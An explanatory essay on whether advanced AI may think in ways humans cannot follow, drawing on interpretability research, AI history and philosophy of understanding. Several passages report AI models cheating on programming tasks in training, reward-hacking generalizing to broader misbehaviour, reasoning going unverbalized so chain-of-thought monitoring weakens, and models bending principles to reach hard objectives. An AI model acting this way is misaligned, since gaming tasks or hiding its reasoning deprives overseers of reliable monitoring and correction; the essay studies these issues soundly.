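# Whether advanced AI may think in ways humans cannot follow, and whether human description limits our understanding of it

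## What it means to follow how a machine thinks

*An Alien Mind* (2026) is an essay about the pace and dangers of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published it on OpenAI's website on 6 September 2026. Most of it concerns safety: how to get AI systems to act well, how to monitor them, and when to slow down. Near the beginning, Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed", and that although researchers can learn something about the small mechanisms inside it, "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand".

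The remark touches on two claims that people often make together. The first is that advanced AI may think in ways people cannot follow. The second is that our ability to describe how such an intelligence works limits our understanding of it. A person could accept the first claim and reject the second. She might expect AI to produce too much reasoning for people to follow, and see no connection between that and our ability to describe it.

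"Thinking" here means only the processing that leads from a system's inputs to its outputs. Words like "mind" and "think" also raise the question of whether the system has experiences, but that question is separate from both claims, which are about how the machine works. Biologists can work out how a bat finds a moth by echo without settling what the bat feels.

### Weights, activations and training

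ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. Each model is a neural network, which only loosely resembles a brain and chains together many simple operations on numbers, some of which represent words.

A single unit of such a network might receive two numbers, 2 and 1. It multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by −0.3, adds the products, and passes the result, 0.7, on to other units. If the inputs were 1 and 4, the sum would be −0.7, and in many networks the unit would then pass on a zero. The multipliers 0.5 and −0.3 are weights (many writers say "parameters", a slightly wider term), and they stay the same for every input once training is over. The results, 0.7 and 0, are activations, the numbers that the network produces while it handles one particular input. A large model has billions of weights or more, and its units are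 arranged in layers, with the activations of one layer serving as the inputs to the next. The final output is a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in the text.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that researchers don't know how to pick good weights in advance, so they start with random ones. The model gets a snippet of real text and predicts the next word. A separate algorithm then adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the correct word a little more likely. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* measures the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error grows as *w* grows, and η is a small step size. The model goes through this trillions of times. Later stages of training may reward good answers instead of correct next-word predictions, but they too make small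 adjustments to the weights. Pachocki is describing this process when he calls AI, to a first approximation, the product of one straightforward optimization step, repeated on an enormous amount of computing power.

No one at any stage writes a rule such as "answer a French question in French". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". This is why people talk of growing a model. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the same word in an article by Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026). Heaven compares training to making a tree grow in a certain shape, because one can steer it but not decide where each branch and leaf will go.

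*我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us", 2026), an essay on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, criticizes the metaphor in a reply to Pachocki. It argues that people control the data, the measure of error, the optimization method and when training starts and stops, so calling the result "grown" shifts responsibility off the makers. This seems right about responsibility, but it is a much weaker objection to the point about understanding. People can control all of these things and still not understand the system they produce, just as a gardener can choose the seed, the soil and the planting day without knowing how a tomato plant works.

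### Having every number and no explanation

This ignorance is odd because developers can read every weight of their own models and record every activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the situation to that of a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces, and can measure and move each atom at will. The observations are exact and the experiments repeat perfectly. Even so, they write, we understand each individual part but not the system.

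Large models are hard to follow partly because of their size. Heaven reports that a model with 200 billion parameters, printed in 14-point type, would fill 46 square miles of paper, about enough to cover San Francisco. Reading one number per second without sleeping would take more than 6,300 years. The weights determine what the model will write, so a person with unlimited time could do all the multiplications by hand and arrive at the model's next word, but she would have no better idea of why the model produced that word.

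"A description of the model" can mean either a full specification or a graspable description. A full specification states the system completely at the lowest level, for example by listing its weights. A graspable description is short enough, and uses familiar enough concepts, for a person to understand and reason with. Every trained network has a full specification, but graspable descriptions are scarce. The research field called interpretability tries to produce them by finding out what goes on inside trained models.

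Researchers can sometimes describe a model's computation in terms people can follow. In the Python programming language, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The OpenAI researchers trained small language models under a constraint that forced most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each unit with only a few connections. They then cut a model down to the smallest part that could still pick the right closing mark, and they could explain what this tiny part did. Early in the network, two units turn the opening mark into two signals, one showing that a quotation mark is present and the other showing which kind it is. A later operation finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. This small part does the job with the rest of the model removed, and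 the model fails at the task if the part's few connections are removed. These tests support the simple description that the model finds which mark opened the text and repeats it. The models studied are much smaller than the leading ones, and large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

### What a representation is

In that example, one signal inside the network stood for the kind of quotation mark. Such a signal is a representation, a pattern of activations that reliably tracks something and affects what the network does next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three tests for a representation, adapted from an account by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, the pattern must carry enough information about the thing for a simple detector to tell from the activations alone whether the thing is there. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse.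 Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent. If researchers insert it where it doesn't belong, the network should become more likely to treat the input as having a property it lacks.

The requirement of use rules out correlations that play no part in how the model works. A car's paint fades with age, for example, but the paint doesn't affect the engine. An experiment that Anthropic ran in 2024 illustrates the third test. According to Heaven, its researchers found a part of the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased the numbers there, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer and even described itself as the bridge. None of this requires the model to have experiences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that they use "representation" to mean that something is *about* something, without making any claim about consciousness.

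People already have a name for the Golden Gate Bridge, but they may not have one for everything a model tracks. It therefore helps to have a neutral term, machine concept, for any distinction that a model represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. (People can lack a word for a concept they have. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers, who have only one, can still see the difference.) Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) caution in *Xeno-Interpretability* that researchers might locate a representation, measure when it is active, alter it and record the effect on the model's behaviour without being able to state what distinction it represents.

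### What a chain of thought is

Since late 2024, when OpenAI announced its model o1, many leading systems have been reasoning models, which write a text for themselves, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Heaven likens it to a scratch pad for partial answers, possible errors and next steps. The model writes it one word at a time, with a full pass through the network for each. Everything written so far becomes part of the input for the next word, so the text is working material as well as a record.

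A chain of thought is also far easier to read than activations because it is more or less in ordinary language, though sometimes just barely. One OpenAI model that cheated on programming tasks during training wrote, "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." A chain of thought contains what the model has put into words, a "verbalized reasoning process" in Pachocki's phrase, and he reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less to monitor its models.

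### Four ways of failing to follow

Following a piece of reasoning means understanding why each step leads to the next. It is often reasonable to accept a result without this understanding. Most people, for example, trust a pocket calculator's square roots without knowing how it finds them. When people say they cannot follow a machine, at least four different things may have gone wrong.

A machine's reasoning may be too long or too fast for a person to follow. For example, a bank computes the interest on a million accounts overnight. Although any customer could check one of the sums, nobody could check them all by morning.

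People may also be unable to follow reasoning because they can't see it. If a pupil hands in the right answer to a maths problem without any working, the teacher can't follow the working, even though she would easily understand it if she saw it. An AI company may withhold a model's chain of thought from users, as OpenAI did when it released the first version of o1. Or the model may never put its reasoning into words, which worries Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that more of the thinking in capable models now takes place internally "without being verbalized".

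A person may also see everything, at a comfortable pace, and still not follow it because the concepts are unfamiliar. Someone at her first cricket match sees the ball hit the batter's pad and the batter walk off, but without the concept of leg before wicket, she doesn't know why. A friend could teach it to her in ten minutes. Other concepts take years of study, but they can still be learned.

Last, the reasoning may depend on concepts that no human could ever learn. No human example can illustrate this, because anyone who could explain such a concept would show that humans can learn it. The usual substitute is an animal, such as a dog that watches its owner fill in a tax return every year but can never grasp the idea of taxable income. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that matter to a model's behaviour and are similarly beyond human understanding. Whether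 any exist is an open question.

Only concepts that no human could learn would limit our understanding in principle. The familiar remedies for the other obstacles are more time and better tools, disclosure or instruments that look inside the system, and teaching. These remedies may fail in practice. A regulator who has a week to decide whether a system is safe cannot do 6,300 years of reading. But a shorter description, if someone found one, would help her because her obstacle is a shortage of time, whereas it would not help the dog, which is unable to learn the concept.

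Pachocki does not seem to have meant the last of these. Pierucci and colleagues read his phrase "alien mind" as a point about where the intelligence comes from and what it can do, with no suggestion that it has concepts humans cannot grasp, and his essay supports that reading. He compares the study of AI to neuroscience, and the present state of neuroscience does not prove that brains are unknowable. He also thinks it unlikely that researchers will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they have learned to new situations, "at least without the help of more powerful AI", which leaves open the possibility of such a theory. The critic on Huxiu accuses him of presenting something science has not yet explained as "unknowable in principle". That is an uncharitable reading of Pachocki's sentence, which is in the present tense and does not contain the word "never".

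Still, it is easy to slide, as the critic describes, from a claim about size to a claim about a limit in principle. Dan Mossing, a research scientist at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that "you can never really fully grasp it in a human brain". Heaven quotes him right after the image of a city covered in paper, and as a remark about size it is surely true. To establish a limit in principle, someone would have to show that the model relies on a concept that no amount of time, disclosure or teaching could make understandable to humans.

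## The older view that AI would think like people, only better

For much of the history of AI, the people who expected machines to overtake humans thought the machines would draw inferences, remember and plan much as a person does, but faster, for longer and with fewer mistakes. Many of them also believed that they would have to describe human thinking before they could build a machine that did it. If they were right, people would always have some account of how an intelligent machine worked.

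### Describing thought in order to build it

The belief is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the remark as an early warning against hype. The remark also implies that a machine's abilities are limited by its makers' knowledge.

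The field's founding document rests on a more hopeful version of the same idea. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College working on "artificial intelligence", a name they had just coined. The project would start from the conjecture that, in principle, people could describe learning and every other feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also speculated about what such a description would look like. Much of human thought, they suggested, consists of handling words according to rules, so forming a generalization means admitting a new word along with rules about what follows from sentences that contain it. A child who learns the word "pet", for instance, would gain a rule that lets her infer "someone looks after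 Rex" from "Rex is a pet".

McCarthy and colleagues thought the main difficulty was "our inability to write programs" that made full use of the computers of the day, rather than the machines' slow speed and small memory.

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon soon wrote such a program, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in elementary logic with rules of thumb like those people use, instead of trying every possible proof. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) argued that such a program is a theory of human problem solving because it yields testable predictions, such as which problems a person who thinks this way will solve and how long each will take relative to the others. Newell and Simon later asked students to think aloud while they worked on logic exercises, and modelled another program, the General Problem Solver, on the transcripts. The General Problem Solver compares the present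 situation with the goal, picks out a difference and looks for an action that would reduce it. If that action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new goal. A traveller reasons like this when she decides to take a taxi to the airport, finds that her phone is flat, and looks for a charger.

Such a program fully specifies what the machine does, and anyone trained to read it can explain why the machine behaved as it did. Its makers could therefore treat building a mind and understanding it as a single achievement. Edward Feigenbaum, another pioneer, wrote in 1963 that AI researchers took the processes behind human thinking to be ultimately "perfectly explicable".

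Bender argues that calling the Dartmouth assumption a conjecture let its proposers avoid supporting it or defining its terms. She borrows the word "makeism" from the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues for the belief that people can rebuild cognition on a computer and will understand it once they have. She also finds it suspect that promoters of language models call the models' abilities mysterious, because in her view people who can build a thing ought to be able to understand it. That suspicion would be reasonable about the Logic Theorist, whose makers wrote every rule, but it is much weaker when applied to a network whose weights come from training.

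### Good's machine and the copied brain

The statistician I. J. Good made the most influential forecast in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

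Good thought that the designers would first need to know more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and that Man would probably build the machine "in his own image". He imagined a vast network of artificial neurons that would learn from reward and punishment, so teaching it would be like teaching a child. It would need to handle ordinary language well so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. But he did not think the designers would need a complete theory of meaning, because the network could pick up most of what it needed by itself. Good had already dropped part of the Dartmouth plan, since his designers would only have to describe how the machine learns, not what it learns.

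The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed copying the brain directly. In a scene in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that imitates it, and adjusts the program until its signals match the tissue's. The patient can press a button to switch the program in and out, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer, until the whole mind runs on a computer.

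Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain by starting with the retina, which sends the brain about a million signals ten times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out each signal, so the retina does the work of one billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a figure about 2,000 times higher in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008). He forecast that people would have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. Although he mentioned neural networks and other learning methods, he thought programmers would ultimately succeed by "copying the best intelligent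 entity we can get our hands on".

Kurzweil gave two reasons for scanning a brain. Researchers might want to learn how it processes information and use the same methods in machines, as he said engineers had already done with the early stages of hearing. Or they might want to "download" it, recording every neuron, connection and chemical concentration and re-creating it all on a computer. He thought downloading would still require understanding local processes, such as how a small cluster of neurons behaves, but nobody would have to understand how all the clusters work together. So even on the older view, people could build a mind that thought just like a person, and have a full specification of it, yet possibly understand its workings no better than they understood the original brain's.

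### Early doubts

Some of the people who shaped the older view doubted parts of it. In his 1950 essay on whether machines can think, Turing proposed educating a machine like a child, and he observed that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. The Dartmouth proposal had an item on networks of artificial neurons, which might form concepts without anyone writing them down. Good limited his predictions to the first ultraintelligent machine. Machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

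In the novel *Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, a military supercomputer loses interest in strategy and lectures to scientists, simplifying heavily because much of its thought is beyond them. Another machine in the book, Honest Annie, does not bother to talk to people at all. Moravec had a similar worry. He pictured humans spending their long lives staring at machines that described their discoveries "in baby-talk that we can understand", and he recommended copying one's mind into a computer partly to avoid this.

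In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. He called human thinking that is merely sped up "weak superhumanity". To illustrate it, he asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. While a week passed for the captors, a prisoner would have the equivalent of about 19,000 years to plan an escape. By "strong superhumanity" he meant a mind that differs from ours in more than its speed. He couldn't say precisely what it would be like, but he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. He thought many speculations about superintelligence considered only the weak kind.

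The dog example is a good reason to think that speed can't always make up for a missing ability, but it doesn't settle whether people lack an ability that machines could have.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later divided superintelligence into three forms in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His definitions appear in reference entries on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. According to the entry *Speed superintelligence*, a speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present system across many general fields. According to *Quality superintelligence*, a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Speed superintelligence fits the older view exactly, and so does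 a collective whose members think like people. No one can follow everything that happens in a company of ten thousand engineers, but each engineer's thoughts are of a kind that people have. Quality superintelligence is the same as Vinge's strong form, and it might involve thoughts of a kind that people don't have.

### A human mind at a thousand times the speed

Suppose the older view had been right, and Moravec's patient now runs on a computer a thousand times faster than before. In one day the copied mind does 1,000 days of thinking, or about 2.7 years, and writes down all its reasoning in plain English. A person who read the first day's entries at the pace of human thought, without sleeping, would finish 2.7 years later, when the machine would have done about 2,700 years of thinking.

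She could follow any single step in this diary after catching up on the background, but she could not follow all of them. A thousand readers working round the clock could cover the diary between them, each taking one day's worth of thought, but none of them would have followed the whole. They might all miss a plan that developed slowly over the equivalent of two years.

The fast mind could help by summarizing its work every evening, much as a doctoral student explains years of research to her examiners in an afternoon. People would understand the summary because it would use concepts they have or can learn. They would still depend on the mind's choice of what to leave out, and could check that choice only by going back to the diary.

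The background could itself become a problem. In a month the machine would do more than 80 years of thinking, which Moravec rounded up to a century. People can usually learn a subject far faster than others discovered it, as school students do with calculus, so they could follow the machine's ideas at first. But the machine would keep making discoveries a thousand times faster than people, and its human pupils would eventually fall behind.

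The plain English diary was also a generous assumption. The computer would actually contain billions of simulated neurons, and an observer would have to work out the mind's thoughts from those or ask it what it was thinking. Moravec also did not expect the mind to stay human for long. He thought that, with so much time available, it would soon want to delay the onset of boredom, and then to enlarge its short-term memory to handle problems with many layers of sidetracks. If a step requires holding fifty things in mind at once, slowing it down doesn't make it much easier for a human to follow.

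In an earlier version of the story, in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986), the surgeon also occasionally merges several pieces of the simulation into one more efficient program that does the same job. Moravec explains how a long process can become a short one with a story about the mathematician Gauss, whose teacher told him as a boy to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98 and so on make fifty pairs that each add up to 101, so the answer is 50 × 101 = 5,050. This shortcut is easier to understand than the long sum, but others may be harder, because a more efficient program only has to reach the same results and may leave out the steps that a person would have recognized.

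The older view implies that humans could understand every concept an AI used in each step of its thinking, as long as its mind remained humanlike. But people could still lack the time to follow all the steps, and they might not know how the simulated neurons produced them.

### Building without describing

Attempts to build AI by describing human thought lost ground because other methods worked better. In a short 2019 essay called "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but simpler methods that could use more and more computing power eventually overtook it. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers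 who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Two decades later, programs that combined search and learning had similar success in Go. Move 37 in a 2016 game by one of them, AlphaGo, looked like a mistake to professionals. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that researchers should build only the methods that let a machine discover them for itself.

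Pachocki writes that growing computing power drives progress in machine intelligence, a view he says OpenAI took deeply to heart around 2017. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. This reverses the Dartmouth order of work. It also reverses the diagnosis of McCarthy and his colleagues, who thought that programming held them back more than hardware did.

None of this strictly refutes the Dartmouth conjecture. The full specification of a trained network is a precise description, and another computer can use it to reproduce everything the network does. Arguably, the conjecture has even come true for every feature of intelligence that today's models have. But the expectation that people would write the description themselves, and therefore understand it, was wrong. Sutton showed that engineers can do without descriptions of minds that people can understand, which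 removed the main practical reason for finding any, but he did not show that no such descriptions exist.

People who held the older view had mixed success as forecasters. Pachocki thinks events are in line with Kurzweil's predictions about when machines would start to exceed people, but those machines did not come from brain scans. Good came closer on the method, with his large neural network and its use of rewards and punishments, but he thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive before 2000.

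### One scale or many

The older view usually pictured intelligence as a ladder that machines would climb, passing animals, then people, and continuing upward. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, attribute versions of this picture to Kurzweil and Bostrom, and trace the idea of its top rung to Good. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them.

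Suppose a system scores 9 for mathematics and 2 for coping with everyday situations, and a typical person scores 5 for each. If mathematics counts for 70 per cent of the total, the system gets 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9, more than the person's 5. If mathematics counts for 30 per cent, the system gets only 4.1. Neither weighting is the correct one, so it makes little sense to ask whether the system or the person is more intelligent overall.

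This is a strong objection to the idea of a single human level that machines must reach before they can go beyond it. It has less force against Good's definition, which describes a machine that surpasses people in *all* intellectual activities. A system that scored 9 and 6 would beat the person on any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for such a machine but think an uneven one is much more likely. Pachocki writes that the intelligence now coming out of training is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", and that an AI only has to surpass enough human abilities, not all of them, to be very useful or very dangerous.

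Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the machine pattern "strange intelligence". They also distinguish acting like us (outward familiarity) from doing so through the same mechanisms (inward familiarity). Programs that label photographs are outwardly familiar most of the time, but a change too slight for a person to notice can make them give a wildly wrong label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "an alien reasoning process" and side with Ilyas and colleagues against critics who took the errors as proof that the programs had learned nothing real about the objects.

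The phrase suggests more than the finding supports. People may be able to fully understand a feature they can't see once an instrument shows it to them. For example, they can't see the ultraviolet markings on a flower, but they can photograph them with the right camera and explain why bees head for them.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly moves more quickly from the claim that AI will think differently to the claim that people won't be able to understand it. *Why we need to create AI that thinks* (Kelly, 2017) argues that human thinking is "only one species of thinking", and that the most important thinking machines will be "those that think what we can't think". Kelly's list of possible minds includes one that runs on quantum computers and whose logic people cannot understand, but he gives no reason why they couldn't. His example from his own life is a Google program that could instantly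 find every bicycle, bridge or picture of his mother among 130,000 of his snapshots. This memory is impressive, but the older view also predicted that AI would remember more than people do.

*The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a better argument for expecting AI to think differently from people. People who know only one example of something tend to assume that its details are necessary. Someone who had seen birds but no aeroplanes might think that anything that flies must flap its wings, and someone who knew only human arms might expect a robot arm to bleed. Likewise, people who know only human minds will expect an AI to work like one.

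However, whether a machine thinks like a person is a separate question from whether people can understand how it works. The aeroplane doesn't fly the way a bird does, but engineers understand it well enough to design the next one. People think with human brains, yet nobody can fully explain how those brains work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell treats these questions separately in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She calls AI an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms, and proposes studying it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals.

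### What survives of the older view

The older view still has followers. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined "a country of geniuses in a data center", which Bender interprets as programs that think like people, but better. Today's language models give the view some support. They learn from text that people wrote, and keeping track of who is angry with whom helps a model predict the next line of a quarrel. Reasoning models also do much of their work in more or less ordinary language. Users routinely describe a model as confused, or as having misunderstood the question, and this often helps them get a better answer.

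In 2026, researchers at Anthropic offered a theory to explain this, which they call the persona selection model. In this theory, a network first learns to imitate a huge range of characters, real and fictional, because their words fill the text it is trained on. Later training selects one of these characters, a helpful assistant, and refines it. One can then predict what the system will do by asking what a character like that would do. This would help explain some odd results. When Anthropic's researchers trained a network in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to behave badly in ways unrelated to programming. That would be surprising if the network had learned only a trick, but less so if the training had selected the sort of character who cheats.

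The researchers also discuss a rival view, in which the network is like a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the assistant is a character played by something alien with its own aims, and psychological terms would describe only the character. Ordinary conversations can't show which view is right, because the assistant would usually stay in character under either one. The views differ on what would happen when staying in character conflicts with whatever else the network has learned to pursue.

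Pachocki gives a reason to doubt that the human part will last. He cites the persona selection model as an example of an approach that tries to get good behaviour out of what a model learned in its initial training, and he thinks the results may not withstand much further training. He warns that a model whose thoughts are generally good can learn to bend them as needed if its training rewards it for reaching very hard objectives. He believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. People also bend their principles to suit their goals, so even this failure can be described in human terms, as rationalizing. But this is the kind of description people give of one another, and someone can predict that a neighbour will make excuses without knowing what happens in his brain.

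## The argument that description sets the limit of understanding

Someone who can predict a neighbour's excuses understands him to some degree. Whether our descriptions limit our understanding of AI depends partly on how valuable this predictive kind of understanding is.

1. To understand an intelligence is to grasp a description of how it works.
2. People can grasp only descriptions of limited length, in concepts they have or can learn.
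3. What matters in the workings of an advanced AI has no description within those limits.
4. So our understanding of such an AI has a ceiling, and our capacity for description sets it.

The conclusion follows if three premises are true: that understanding needs a description, that some descriptions are beyond people, and that the AI has no description people can grasp. Evidence for one premise is not evidence for the others.

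Nobody seems to have made this argument as a whole. It is a reconstruction from claims that several writers make separately, and most of them would reject at least one step.

### Who believes which part

Pachocki comes closest to the third premise when he says that the overall action of AI evades a description we can fully understand. He adds that the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. But he doesn't say what understanding consists of.

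The sentence "We can't understand what we can't describe" sums up the description argument. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), attributes it to an imagined opponent, who thinks our existing words must be enough to explain AI because an explanation we couldn't put into words would explain nothing. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that ordinary language may well be able to describe any concept, but often at such length that the description is useless in practice, as it would be if we had no word for "house" and had to describe one every time. They propose coining new words for machine concepts, which makes sense only if the limit on our descriptions can change.

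So an optimist can also use the slogan. If understanding takes a description, and language can describe anything given enough sentences, then we can in principle understand everything about AI.

Pierucci and colleagues treat the third premise as an open question for experiments, and they support something like the second with an argument about how many distinctions finite descriptions can pick out. They appear to reject the first. They imagine researchers finding a pattern of activations that occurs with certain mathematical proofs, musical passages and social encounters. Strengthening the pattern changes the model's planning and choice of words, and suppressing it removes these effects. They hold that understanding such a pattern does not require translating it into a familiar concept.

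However, everything the researchers in this story know can be written down. The example is evidence against the idea that a description must use familiar concepts, but not against the idea that understanding requires a description. How much the researchers understand is also debatable. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades and know its doses, effects and dangers, but they still argue about how it works. Most people would say that psychiatrists partly understand lithium.

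Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept the first premise almost unchanged, since they think a person understands a phenomenon when she grasps an accurate explanation of it. They conjecture that the third premise is false. The strong form of their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have not yet defined this class. They give no arguments for the principle, but propose it because they think interpretability has little hope of succeeding if it is false.

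### Two meanings of "description"

The argument works only if "description" means the same thing throughout. If it means a full specification, the third premise is false, because developers already have one for every model they train. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that starting with the specification reverses the usual order of science. A physicist observes the weather and looks for mathematics that describes it, whereas an interpretability researcher starts with the mathematics and experiments to find out what it means.

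The third premise could be true only if "description" means a description people can grasp, and then the first premise must mean that too. So "no one can describe how it works" means at most that the available words and numbers are too many, or at the wrong level, for people to grasp. It can easily be misread as a claim that the workings of the machine cannot be put into words at all.

A complete map of a system can be at the wrong level of detail for understanding it, even when the system is small. Biologists have mapped all of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, but Hewitt and colleagues note that the map has not been enough for anyone to understand how the nervous system works. They also ask which level of detail would be right for an AI: its layers, its individual units, its code, the silicon it runs on, or the atoms in the silicon. Nobody would choose the atoms, although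 describing them would leave out the least.

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard way to sort such levels in his 1982 book *Vision*. He distinguished three levels for any machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers what physically carries out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. It adds, because the bill shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods. It may add digit by digit from the right, carrying as children do at school, and it may do this with cogs or chips. A technician could have the whole wiring diagram and not notice that the register adds, and few customers know how it adds, though they all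 know that it does.

A small neural network shows how the middle level can go missing. In 2023 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and his colleagues studied a network that had learned clock arithmetic. On an ordinary clock 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12, and their clock had 113 hours instead. They had every weight, and since they had set the task themselves, they knew what the network was computing. What they lacked was the algorithm. It turned out that the network represented each number as an angle and combined the angles with trigonometric formulas such as

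cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*,

in effect turning a hand around a dial. Hardly anyone would do sums this way, but a person who remembers some trigonometry can follow it.

Before that discovery, someone might have said that the network adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. This explanation would have predicted the right answers but been wrong about how the network reached them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call correctly predicting a model's outputs behavioural faithfulness. They want interpretability to aim for explanatory faithfulness, where the steps in the explanation match the steps in the model.

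A large language model, then, has a complete description at the implementation level. Its description at the computational level is partial, because "it predicts the next word" is true but doesn't explain much about what the model computes while it answers a legal question. Descriptions are most lacking at the algorithmic level, and the third premise is most plausible as a claim about that level.

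The phrase "what matters" in the third premise also needs a more specific meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. A company that wants its chatbot to be less rude needs only a rough account of what makes it rude, but a government that wants a guarantee that the same chatbot will never help anyone build a weapon needs a much finer account. People might be able to understand the model well enough for the first purpose but never well enough for the second.

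### Knowing a little and working out the rest

The first premise is that understanding means grasping a description. Philosophers who study understanding mostly agree that having the right information isn't enough. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, recalls a student who memorized a whole logic proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. A logician remembers only the rules of the system and the general plan of the proof, and can rebuild the rest.

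Wilkenfeld generalizes from this. One person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can produce more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. To measure shortness he borrows an idea from statistics, the minimum description length, which looks for the hypothesis *H* that makes the following total as small as possible:

length of *H* + length of the data when described with the help of *H*.

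A row of 1,000 digits that alternates between 0 and 1 except in three places takes 1,000 characters to copy out. Writing "Alternate, starting with 0" and listing the three exceptions takes only a few dozen. The shorter version also has to be one that people can use. A zip file is shorter than the original document, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, but nobody would understand the document better by reading the zip file.

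This account supports the second premise, because understanding is a state of somebody's mind and must be simple enough to fit there, however complicated its object is. But it also makes the third premise harder to establish, because most of what people understand is too complicated for them to describe in full. No one could list every transaction in an economy, yet someone who has learned about supply and demand can say roughly what will happen to oil prices when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast. So a defender of the description argument has to show that no small set of principles would let people work out what they want to know about an AI model, and the model's enormous size isn't enough to show that.

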